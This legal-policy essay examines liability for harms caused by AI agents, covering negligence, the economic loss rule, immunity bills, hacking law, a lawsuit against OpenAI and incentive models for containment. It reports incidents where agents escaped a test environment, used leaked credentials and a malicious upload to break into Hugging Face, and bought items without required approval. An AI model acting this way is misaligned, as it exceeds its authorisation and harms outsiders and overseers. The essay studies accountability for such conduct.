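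The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls litigation "anything but efficient" and argues that vague liability laws freeze markets and delay better products. The cost of lawsuits is a good reason to leave small, isolated losses with the victim, but a weaker one when the same fault harms thousands of people. One case can then settle many claims, and the threat of a suit may prevent further harm without a trial.

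Liability might also keep useful agents off the market. The Fulcrum reports the view that holding developers liable for every use of their tools would make AI too expensive to build in the United States and send the work abroad. A more precise version concerns benefits that a developer can't charge for. For example, an agent that finds security holes in free software might earn its developer $2 million a year, save $10 million for companies that never pay for it, and cause $3 million in accidental damage. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would withdraw the agent, leaving society $9 million a year worse off. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes better account of such benefits.

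Hyperdimensional supports this case with examples of technologies that grew up with limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and, above all, software. The rocket example helps developers less than it seems to. American law makes launch companies and their customers, who chose to take part, waive claims against each other and bear their own losses. But people living under the flight path can still claim, and the launch company must carry insurance for damage to outsiders.

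### The economic loss rule

Courts often leave a purely financial loss with the victim even when the defendant was plainly careless. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, traces this practice to four kinds of case:

- A toaster that explodes can lead to a tort claim, but a toaster that won't toast leads only to a claim under the contract of sale.
- A homeowner whose builder bungles the job must likewise sue on the contract.
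- A town's consultant wrongly reports that a contractor's work is substandard, and the contractor pays to redo it. The contractor can't sue the consultant, whose contract was with the town.
- A trucker destroys a bridge, and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers. The restaurant can't sue the trucker.

Many courts merged these results into one broad rule, that negligence law does not cover pure economic loss, and then had to add many exceptions. The phrase "economic loss rule" or "economic loss doctrine" appeared in fewer than 30 American cases before 1985 and in more than 5,000 over the next three decades. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement on the subject, favors a narrower rule that bars negligence claims for financial loss arising from the negotiation or performance of a contract. Even so, as Thomson Reuters summarizes the restatement,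 a duty of care needs "a more specific rationale" than the creation of a risk of economic loss.

Farnsworth gives two reasons for treating financial losses differently from other losses, and rejects the argument that they matter less because they are only money. First, people who deal with each other can divide financial risks by contract, and a court should respect the division they chose. Second, financial losses, unlike fire damage, can spread with no obvious stopping point. If an agent takes a cloud host offline for a day, the host's customers lose sales, their suppliers lose orders, and couriers have fewer parcels to deliver.

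The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how small the difference can be between losses a victim can recover and losses it must bear. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that batch. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have made on four more batches while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from the spoiled metal.

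The same line runs through the losses that follow an agent's intrusion. Say an agent breaks into a cloud host, which shuts down for two days to investigate:

| Loss | Likely result of a negligence claim against the agent's developer or deployer |
|---|---|
| The host's wrecked hardware | Recoverable if the defendant was careless |
| Deleted files | Disputed, since a court may not treat data as property |
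| $200,000 for investigators and staff time | Often blocked unless it follows from property damage |
| $300,000 in fees the host lost while offline | Often blocked unless it follows from property damage |
| $2 million in sales the host's customers lost | Usually blocked; their claim, if any, is under their contracts with the host |

If the agent only copied files, the host and its customers could together lose $2.5 million and recover none of it. Much of the damage at Hugging Face was of this kind.

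The exceptions are mostly for close relationships. Clients can sue careless lawyers and accountants for lost money. An investor can sue an auditor whose report was meant to persuade that investor to buy. Some courts also allow claims by fishermen and by people who missed an inheritance because a lawyer botched a will. The auditor cases might help the bracket supplier if the developer ran a service that confirmed orders to suppliers and carelessly confirmed this one. No exception obviously covers a company whose only connection with the agent is that the agent broke into its systems.

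But Farnsworth's reasons support that company's claim. It had no contract with the developer or deployer and no chance to negotiate one. It is also a single victim with bills it can prove, so paying for its investigation would not lead to endless claims. Farnsworth would decide unfamiliar cases by asking directly whether either reason applies. Under that approach, the host should recover its own costs, but its customers should not recover their lost sales in negligence, because those losses could spread indefinitely and the customers have contracts with the host.

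Ramakrishnan reaches a similar result by another route. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model's behavior closely resembles a person committing a serious wrong. A break-in would qualify, but an agent's misreading "5,000 max" and ordering too many brackets would not, even if the loss were just as large.

### Deployers and strangers

A deployer harmed by its own agent has the weakest claim to compensation. It agreed to the developer's terms, decided what the agent could reach and expected to profit from the agent's work. It could have paid for a better warranty or given the agent read-only access. If it instead chose a cheap agent with few guarantees, full compensation would give it protection it did not pay for.

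This reasoning holds only if the deployer knew roughly what it was getting. OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to make Operator ask before it bought anything, and they failed. A user who relies on such a safeguard has not accepted the risk that it won't work. If the developer promised the safeguard, respecting the contract favors the user, although many contracts disclaim or cap the developer's liability. Consumers also rarely negotiate terms, so their consent means less than a large company's.

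Hugging Face didn't agree to anything, choose any of the permissions or gain anything from OpenAI's test. The argument about precautions still applies to it in part, because a company that leaves a known vulnerability unpatched for a year should probably bear some of its loss. But an outsider has to defend itself against every agent, which is harder than a deployer's task of containing its own.

The argument about useful agents is also weak here. When strangers bear the loss, a harmful agent can look profitable because someone else pays part of its costs. The security agent in the earlier example is an exception, but few agents do that much good for people who never pay for them. The Institute for Law & AI therefore calls for clear liability rules "especially for harms to non-users".

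Some outsiders are less exposed than Hugging Face because they chose to trade with the deployer. The bracket supplier could have required a 30% deposit before cutting steel. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS could have asked it for a guarantee of service. Leaving part of the loss with these outsiders is easier to defend, provided they knew enough to ask for such protection.

### Immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure

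Several bills would go further and block claims that victims might otherwise win, if the developer does something for public safety in return. Haykel calls this the "carrot". California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organizations to audit AI developers. A developer that passed would have a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The economic loss rule already blocks many claims for purely financial losses, so the defense would apply to the claims that victims are otherwise most likely to win.

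The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, asks for disclosure instead of an audit. It would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or accountants, use them to serve clients. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), the developer must publish:

- a model card, which covers the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards;
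- a model specification, which includes its hidden instructions and any guiding document used in training;
- clear documentation for professionals about how the product fails.

The developer may withhold trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must update all three documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. If it misses that deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses its immunity for that harm. The bill does not protect reckless or willful misconduct.

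Suppose an accountant's AI agent pays $50,000 of a client's money to the wrong supplier. If Senator Lummis's bill covers the mistake, the client can sue the accountant but not the developer. That is reasonable when the accountant could have checked the payment. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the senator's office, defends the bill as protection for developers whose tools trained professionals use responsibly. But the immunity also applies to claims by people who aren't clients. If the agent broke into a stranger's network while doing the accounts, and a court counted the break-in as an "error", the stranger could also lose its claim against the developer.

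An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for disasters ("critical harms") if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to PPC Land. Agreeing to follow EU safety requirements would also be enough, according to BillTrack50. OpenAI supported the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that its approach to corporate liability was very weak and that it was unlikely to pass.

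Immunity gives a developer less reason to spend money preventing a break-in, because it won't have to pay for one. Publishing a safety protocol is much cheaper than building a secure test environment, and SB 3444 would reward publication even if the protocol proved inadequate. Haykel adds that auditors who depend on developers for fees may compete by being lenient, that a good audit can become outdated within weeks, and that the most careless developers can decline to take part. OpenAI had cleared Operator for limited release before the agent bought the eggs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

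Proponents of these deals answer that liability applies only after the damage is done, while an audit or a published list of failures can prevent the damage. Ramakrishnan also expects developers who fear lawsuits to investigate and disclose fewer risks. Immunity removes that fear, and developers still have to keep their certificates or update their disclosures to stay immune.

The point about honesty is serious, but it doesn't follow that victims should pay for the disclosures. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that government bodies or independent experts should check developers' work before anything goes wrong. Governments can also require disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers in the state must publish safety frameworks, file transparency reports and report critical incidents from January 2028, much as California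 and New York require.

Other proposals offer narrower protection. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would shield the auditors from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, describes November advice from the administration's AI task force that agencies should limit regulatory liability for companies that report serious incidents. If that account is right, the advice would reduce the threat of government penalties without removing victims' claims.

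Haykel suggests limiting a developer's immunity to professional uses, to damages above a cap, or to claims by people who have a contract with the developer. The contract limit best matches the difference between deployers and strangers. It would bar a claim by the furniture maker, which chose the purchasing agent and could negotiate its terms, but would let a company like Hugging Face sue. This would do little for such a company unless courts or legislators also let it recover financial losses in negligence.

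## Does a company break hacking law when its agent breaks in?

Negligence law often leaves a company like Hugging Face to pay for investigating a break-in, but American hacking law lets a victim recover that cost from the hacker. If OpenAI's staff had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably owe the money, and prosecutors could bring charges. Liability under hacking laws generally depends on whether the system's owner gave permission and on what the intruder intended or knew. Hugging Face clearly gave no permission, but no person at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in, so it is doubtful that anyone had the necessary intent.

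Stanciuc reports Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. The warning fairly describes the problem with hacking law, but it goes too far for American law as a whole, since a careless company might still be liable in negligence.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information as a result. For example, a thief who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, while an employee who may use the company's network but gets into a payroll folder that is off limits to them exceeds authorized access. The law applies to companies as well as people and covers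 practically every computer connected to the internet.

Other provisions deal with damage, such as deleted files. Some apply even if the intruder caused the damage by accident, as long as the entry was intentional. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student, Robert Morris, had released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He meant no harm, but the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to damage them.

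*Morris* is probably the closest precedent for software that exceeds its maker's plans, but it doesn't quite cover OpenAI's case. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI intended to keep its agents inside a test, attacking only the targets there. The precedent would fit better if a security firm sent an agent into a stranger's network to look for weaknesses and the agent then deleted a database.

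A victim can sue for damages under the CFAA, but must prove the same intent a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. In most cases the victim must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These can include the cost of responding to the break-in and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while the service was down. The cloud host spent $200,000 on investigators and staff time and lost $300,000 in fees. Negligence law would often block both claims, but under the CFAA it could recover the whole $500,000 if it proved that the agent's developer or deployer intentionally broke in.

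The law gives the bracket supplier no remedy, because its computers still work and it lost its money on steel. The law also bars civil claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't avoid the intent requirement by arguing that the developer built the agent badly.

### Whose permission counts

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA's phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database for work, but department policy forbade using it for anything else. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down". If the gate to part of a computer is up for someone, entering with a bad motive isn't hacking. The Court left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy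 can too.

Access to the Hugging Face data was restricted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a legal complaint alleges that the agents used leaked credentials to request private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the servers disclose more credentials. The Medicare portal case is less clear because the portal reportedly gave guests access to its statistics. According to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), a federal appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting public data without bypassing a technical barrier does not typically count as unauthorized access. Downloading the portal's public statistics would probably be lawful on that view, but retrieving its credentials would be much harder to defend.

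The bracket order is different because the furniture maker could buy through the finance director's account, while the agent could not buy through its own. If the law treats the agent as the company's tool, the company used an account that was open to it. But if the marketplace had reserved the account for the director personally, the answer might depend on the question *Van Buren* left open.

Often a user consents to access but the site's owner doesn't. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the company Power let people manage several social networks in one place, and Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA once it ignored the letter, because the users' permission was no longer enough.

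The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. But the court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A shop that bans AI agents in its terms therefore has a weaker claim than one that has sent the agent's operator a letter telling it to stop.

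*Amazon v. Perplexity* resembled that case in that shoppers had allowed Perplexity's agent into their accounts and Amazon objected. The Ninth Circuit treated the agent as a tool and the shopper, rather than Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's servers. Amazon therefore lost its temporary injunction, though that ruling does not finally decide the lawsuit.

The results may differ partly because Power's own computers connected to Facebook, while Perplexity's Comet is a browser that runs on the shopper's computer. The *Perplexity* ruling may therefore be less useful to a developer that runs an agent on its own servers.

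The ruling protects some developers but exposes deployers. If the person using a tool is the one accessing the site, Amazon could write to shoppers instead of Perplexity and argue that those who keep using the tool are acting without authorization. The ruling does little to help OpenAI over Hugging Face. OpenAI was using its own agents, so it could hardly blame a separate user and would have to rely on its lack of intent.

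### What somebody at the company must know

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, says he would not use the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to bring charges over these breaches. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorized. No human at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and a prosecutor would have to prove the company's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt.

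An outsider who tricks an agent into hacking someone has the necessary intent, so ordinary hacking law covers them. Mills reports that a June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which AI agents are used to access data unlawfully. That could lead to more prosecutions of people who use agents to hack, but an executive order can't remove the intent requirement for companies whose agents hack without being asked to.

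The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm described the gap at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's agents, the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached.

Ohm's comparison is persuasive about the conduct. An employee who stole credentials to do well on a work assignment would be committing a crime, and American courts generally attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee was doing the job and meant to benefit the company. But in such a case the guilty mind is the employee's, and the law doesn't recognize an agent as having a mind, even if it wrote in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Ohm's comparison therefore shows that a company can escape criminal liability by assigning the work to software, but the intent needed for a crime is still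 missing. He told the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of criminal law.

Courts have one way to find that a company knew something no single employee knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, the court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Different staff at OpenAI had seen separate warnings between May and July. Together, those warnings suggest that OpenAI knew its agents could leave the test environment, but they don't prove it knew the agents would enter another company's servers. Courts are also more reluctant to combine what different employees thought to establish intent than to establish knowledge.

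Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could plausibly say it did not know this might happen. After several breaches, Kajunju argues, the next one is at least "knowing".

It isn't obvious that knowing about a risk amounts to knowing about a break-in. Suppose one test run in 1,000 leads to a break-in, and a company launches 10,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

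$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%.$$

The company can be practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere. A firm that builds a hundred skyscrapers can be almost as certain that a worker will be injured, yet nobody says that it injured the worker knowingly. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on physical harm, the test is whether the defendant was substantially certain to harm a particular person or a small group. People who have servers are too large a group to meet that test.

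Kajunju's argument is much stronger if the company repeats the same test, with the same safeguards switched off, after its agents have attacked Hugging Face, because the company can then name a likely victim. The argument is weaker against a furniture maker that had only read about the breach in a newspaper. It also disadvantages companies that investigate their agents, because each incident they find adds to what they know, while a company that never reads its logs could more easily plead ignorance.

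The usual answer to that problem is the doctrine of *willful blindness*. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court explained that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. An executive who suspects that agents are escaping and orders staff to stop checking would meet that test, but a company that merely bought poor monitoring software would not.

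### Britain and Australia

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as demanding. Its basic offense requires a person to make a computer do something, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing at the time that the access is unauthorized. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so a company couldn't excuse itself by showing that its agent chose the victim from a list of strangers. But OpenAI meant its agents to attack only the test targets.

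A more serious UK offense covers reckless damage to a computer's operation, but the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorized. The Act also doesn't let victims sue for damages, so a British victim would have to rely on negligence or another part of civil law.

Australia's Criminal Code likewise requires that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorized. But it lets courts attribute intention or knowledge to a company more broadly, including when its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, or when it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. A prosecutor could use this rule against a firm that kept running tests after repeated escapes. That would be a new use of the rule, which normally applies when a human did the prohibited act. In response to the Medicare breach, Australia has announced a new AI safety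 regulator and a duty to report hacks, neither of which would depend on proving that OpenAI intended anything.

### LASST v. OpenAI

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, CNBC described a suit against OpenAI as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI company accountable in court for its rogue agents. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face had not, and suggested "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction.

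LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's equivalent of the CFAA. LASST says that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused that access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code). The words "causes to be accessed" help LASST because they cover a company that acts through software, but "knowingly" is harder to prove.

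LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also points out that OpenAI disabled cyber safeguards and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. An agent's knowledge is a doubtful basis for liability if the agent is legally a tool. The argument about staff is better, particularly because, according to the complaint, agents quickly built a new message board after OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. But if the staff thought they had fixed the environment, they were probably careless rather than willfully blind.

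LASST's case also relies on AB 316, California's ban on the autonomy defense. The law should prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, caused the harm. It doesn't obviously help LASST prove knowledge, which it must still do, because OpenAI can deny knowing without claiming that the AI acted on its own. Section 502 makes parents liable in civil cases for hacking by their minor children, so California's legislators have considered when one party should be liable for another's intrusion, but they included no similar rule for software.

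The nonprofit LASST does not own the computers that the agents attacked, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach.

Good precedent supports this kind of standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that an association could sue after its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that work to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST's three briefings might qualify, but OpenAI can argue that explaining AI incidents to the public is the group's ordinary work. AB 316 may cause another problem, because it applies to AI that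 allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". Here the nonprofit's harm is staff time, which is an indirect result of the servers being hacked.

LASST isn't asking for damages because it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't let private plaintiffs recover them. It wants attorneys' fees and an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. Even if LASST won everything it asked for, Hugging Face would get no money. The injunction might also achieve little, since OpenAI already has a legal duty not to knowingly hack people. An order to keep certain safeguards on during cyber tests would be easier to enforce.

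Constantin reports that OpenAI told CNBC the breach was serious and that it had acted in response, but called the suit "completely without merit". A court could dismiss the case for lack of standing without deciding whether OpenAI broke hacking law. LASST also claims that making outsiders bear the cost of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice. This claim doesn't depend on section 502, so it could survive even if nobody at OpenAI had the knowledge that section 502 requires.

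California's attorney general could get into court more easily, because he can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Mills reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's agent incidents on 30 September, the day after LASST sued. He can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the state, not Hugging Face, would collect it.

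Hugging Face, by contrast, could sue under section 502 directly and ask for the cost of checking its systems, with no $5,000 minimum. It would have a better claim to damages than anyone else, although it too would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the intent rule. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to cover "AI agent operators" and "AI agent developers", who would both face criminal and civil liability, but under different tests.

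A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking. The second condition would be easy to prove against a large laboratory. OpenAI, for example, was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke out. Most cases would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, a familiar question in negligence law.

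The operator test is harder to interpret. Mills describes it as covering anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) instead describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause such harm. That version would cover far fewer deployers, since nearly all know that they are running an agent but hardly any know that it will hack someone. "Recklessly" is an odd word to apply to software, since recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. Roll Call reported Hawley's plan as liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly, which makes more sense because it depends on the user's own conduct.

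On that reading, the two tests would apply roughly as follows.

| Incident | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI: arguable, since it had several warnings | OpenAI: depends on whether the test environment and remaining safeguards were reasonable |
| The purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's server to compare prices | The furniture maker: unlikely without a warning | Arguable if earlier tests had shown the agent bypassing logins |
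| Alice's agent hacks the cloud host to book a class | Alice: very unlikely, since she told it to ask first | Company Y: stronger if its tests had shown the agent evading approval |

The bill would make it much easier to hold developers liable, but its test for developers would also make a form of carelessness a crime. Murphy has said executives could go to prison if their products cause harm. Criminal law usually requires at least recklessness for that punishment, and engineers can reasonably disagree about which safeguards an experimental model needs. A safer bill would use the "reasonable safeguards" test for compensation and require recklessness for a conviction. Congress would also have to reconcile the new civil claim with the CFAA's existing ban on suits over negligently designed software.

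Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology neutral. Congress could answer that concern by covering anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers, whether or not the software uses AI. Courts would then also not have to decide which programs count as agents.

The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general pursue operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offenses. The attempt provision would add little for accidental break-ins, since attempting a crime ordinarily requires intending to commit it. Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further in one respect, by making developers pay even if they took reasonable care.

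Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote the next day that they planned to introduce it. The bill had not become law, so it could not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The Constitution also bars Congress from making past conduct a crime.

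Ohm suggested another amendment that would let consumers sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He would impose strict liability only where the attack leads to serious physical injury or death. That rule would help a patient seriously injured after an agent shut down a hospital's computers, but not Hugging Face, which also might not count as a consumer.

### The Federal Trade Commission

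The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Mills reports that the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission have signaled that existing duties apply to companies' use of AI, with no exemption for autonomous systems.

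The FTC has used the unfairness rule in cybersecurity before. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let it pursue a hotel group whose weak security had allegedly allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details. Wyndham was also a victim of the hackers. Using the rule against a company whose own software did the hacking would be new, but arguably easier to justify.

On 30 September 2026, news organizations reported that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. The FTC could find it difficult to prove injury to consumers in the Hugging Face case, where the main victim was a company and the agents took a limited amount of internal data. Its case would be much stronger if an agent exposed thousands of people's medical records.

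The FTC also has limited power to make companies pay. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates it. The order has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable security program without clearly specifying what that involved. An order against an AI developer would need to require particular measures, such as keeping cyber tests off the internet and notifying outsiders within a fixed number of days.

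## How each rule changes spending on containment

Regulators can order a company to adopt particular safeguards, but most decisions about containment are business decisions. A firm has a financial reason to prevent its agent's mistakes if it would have to pay for them. Without that liability, it may still care about its reputation, but it will probably spend less on containment.

Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed putting a loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. In the bracket case, that is the furniture maker, because moving a password to a vault costs far less than retraining a model. In other fields, it can be a different party. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the developer or adviser may well be the least-cost avoider when financial or legal AI gives careless advice or carries out a task wrongly.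 Logue supports strict liability for errors of execution.

Calabresi's principle picks one party, but several parties can often reduce the same risk. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzes such cases with a simple model. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the goal to be the lowest possible total of precaution costs and expected harm:

$$x + y + p(x,y)\,h.$$

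Here *x* is what the developer spends on precautions, *y* is what the deployer spends, *h* is the size of the loss, and *p(x,y)* is the chance of the loss given what both have spent. Shavell applies the formula to an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a cyclist, but it works equally well for two firms that could each protect a third party. Under the formula, spending more on precautions is worthwhile only until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

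### Two precautions against one loss

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent might cause a stranger to lose $100,000. For each deployment, the developer can spend $2,000 to train the agent to stop when it lacks permission and to add an approval step that is on by default. The deployer can spend $1,500 on narrow credentials and on monitoring the agent.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
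|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer only | $2,000 | 6% | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Deployer only | $1,500 | 5% | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| Both | $3,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $5,500 |

Both firms should act. The deployer is the least-cost avoider, but relying on it alone would leave out a $2,000 precaution that prevents another $3,000 of expected loss. If the two precautions together had cut the chance of a loss only to 4%, the total expected cost would have been $7,500, and the deployer alone should have acted.

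The chance that an agent acts outside its authorization never reaches zero, because safeguards can fail. Haykel recounts that OpenAI's Operator, which was supposed to ask before making purchases, bought eggs without asking.

How much each firm spends on containment depends on who pays for the harm. Assume for now that each firm knows these figures, can pay whatever it owes, minimizes its own costs and can't make a deal with the other.

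| Rule | Who takes precautions | Total cost | Who bears the remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim bears the loss | Neither | $10,000 | Victim: $10,000 |
| Developer strictly liable | Developer | $8,000 | Developer: $6,000 |
| Deployer strictly liable | Deployer | $6,500 | Deployer: $5,000 |
| Each firm pays half | Deployer | $6,500 | Each firm: $2,500 |
| Negligence, with the right standard of care | Both | $5,500 | Victim: $2,000 |

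A developer that pays for every loss will spend $2,000 on containment to avoid $4,000 in losses. The deployer then pays nothing for losses whether or not it spends $1,500 on containment, so it won't spend the money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to the longer chain of data suppliers, toolmakers and human supervisors, and warns that any party that bears none of the loss will tend to underinvest.

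If the developer and deployer split the loss equally, only the deployer has a financial reason to take its precaution. That precaution costs $1,500 and prevents at least $4,000 of expected loss, of which the deployer saves at least $2,000. The developer's precaution costs $2,000 and prevents another $3,000, but the developer saves only $1,500 of that.

No other fixed split would lead both parties to take precautions either. The developer would take them only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss, and the deployer would keep taking them alongside a careful developer only if it bore at least 37.5%. Those shares add up to about 104%. In *The Economics of Tort Law*, Dari Mattiacci and Parisi argue more generally that tort liability can't give every party perfect incentives, so lawmakers have to choose among imperfect rules.

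The same training protects all of a developer's customers, so a developer with more customers spends less on each. If its cost per deployment fell to $1,000, it would pay for the training even under the half-and-half split.

A court could also charge each firm the full $100,000, with one payment going to the victim and the other to the state. Shavell has suggested damages paid to the state for accidents between autonomous vehicles. Both firms would then take precautions, but they would expect to pay $7,500 for a deployment that costs society $5,500, so they would forgo some useful deployments.

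Courts often divide damages by comparing the parties' responsibility. Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, find that dividing strict liability this way leads to too little care when one party's precaution can replace the other's. The precautions in the example partly replace each other. When each precaution is worth more with the other in place, Guttel and Leshem predict that the parties will compete to reduce their shares of the blame and spend too much. An approval step and a trained person to read the requests are precautions of this second kind.

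Negligence does better because a careless firm can owe the whole loss. If the deployer is careful, a developer that skips its precaution expects to pay $5,000, which it can avoid by spending $2,000. A careless deployer working with a careful developer expects to pay $6,000, four times the cost of its precaution.

### How much firms use agents

The negligence rule leaves the stranger with $2,000 of expected loss. Suppose a deployment is worth $4,000. The two firms spend $3,500 on precautions and owe nothing more, so they go ahead and gain $500. Including the stranger's loss, the total cost is $5,500, which is $1,500 more than the deployment is worth.

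Shavell calls this a problem with the *level of activity*. A careful driver who makes too many trips still causes too many accidents. If *z* is the number of deployments and *b(z)* is their total benefit, the gain to society is

$$b(z) - z\,[x + y + p(x,y)\,h].$$

A firm that meets the standard of care doesn't pay for the losses its agents still cause, so it ignores them. Courts rarely ask whether the firm should have used an agent less often, and they would need to know a lot about its business to answer.

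Strict liability can have the opposite effect. If only the deployer is liable, it faces a total cost of $6,500 and turns down a deployment worth $6,000, even though that deployment would have been worthwhile with both precautions in place.

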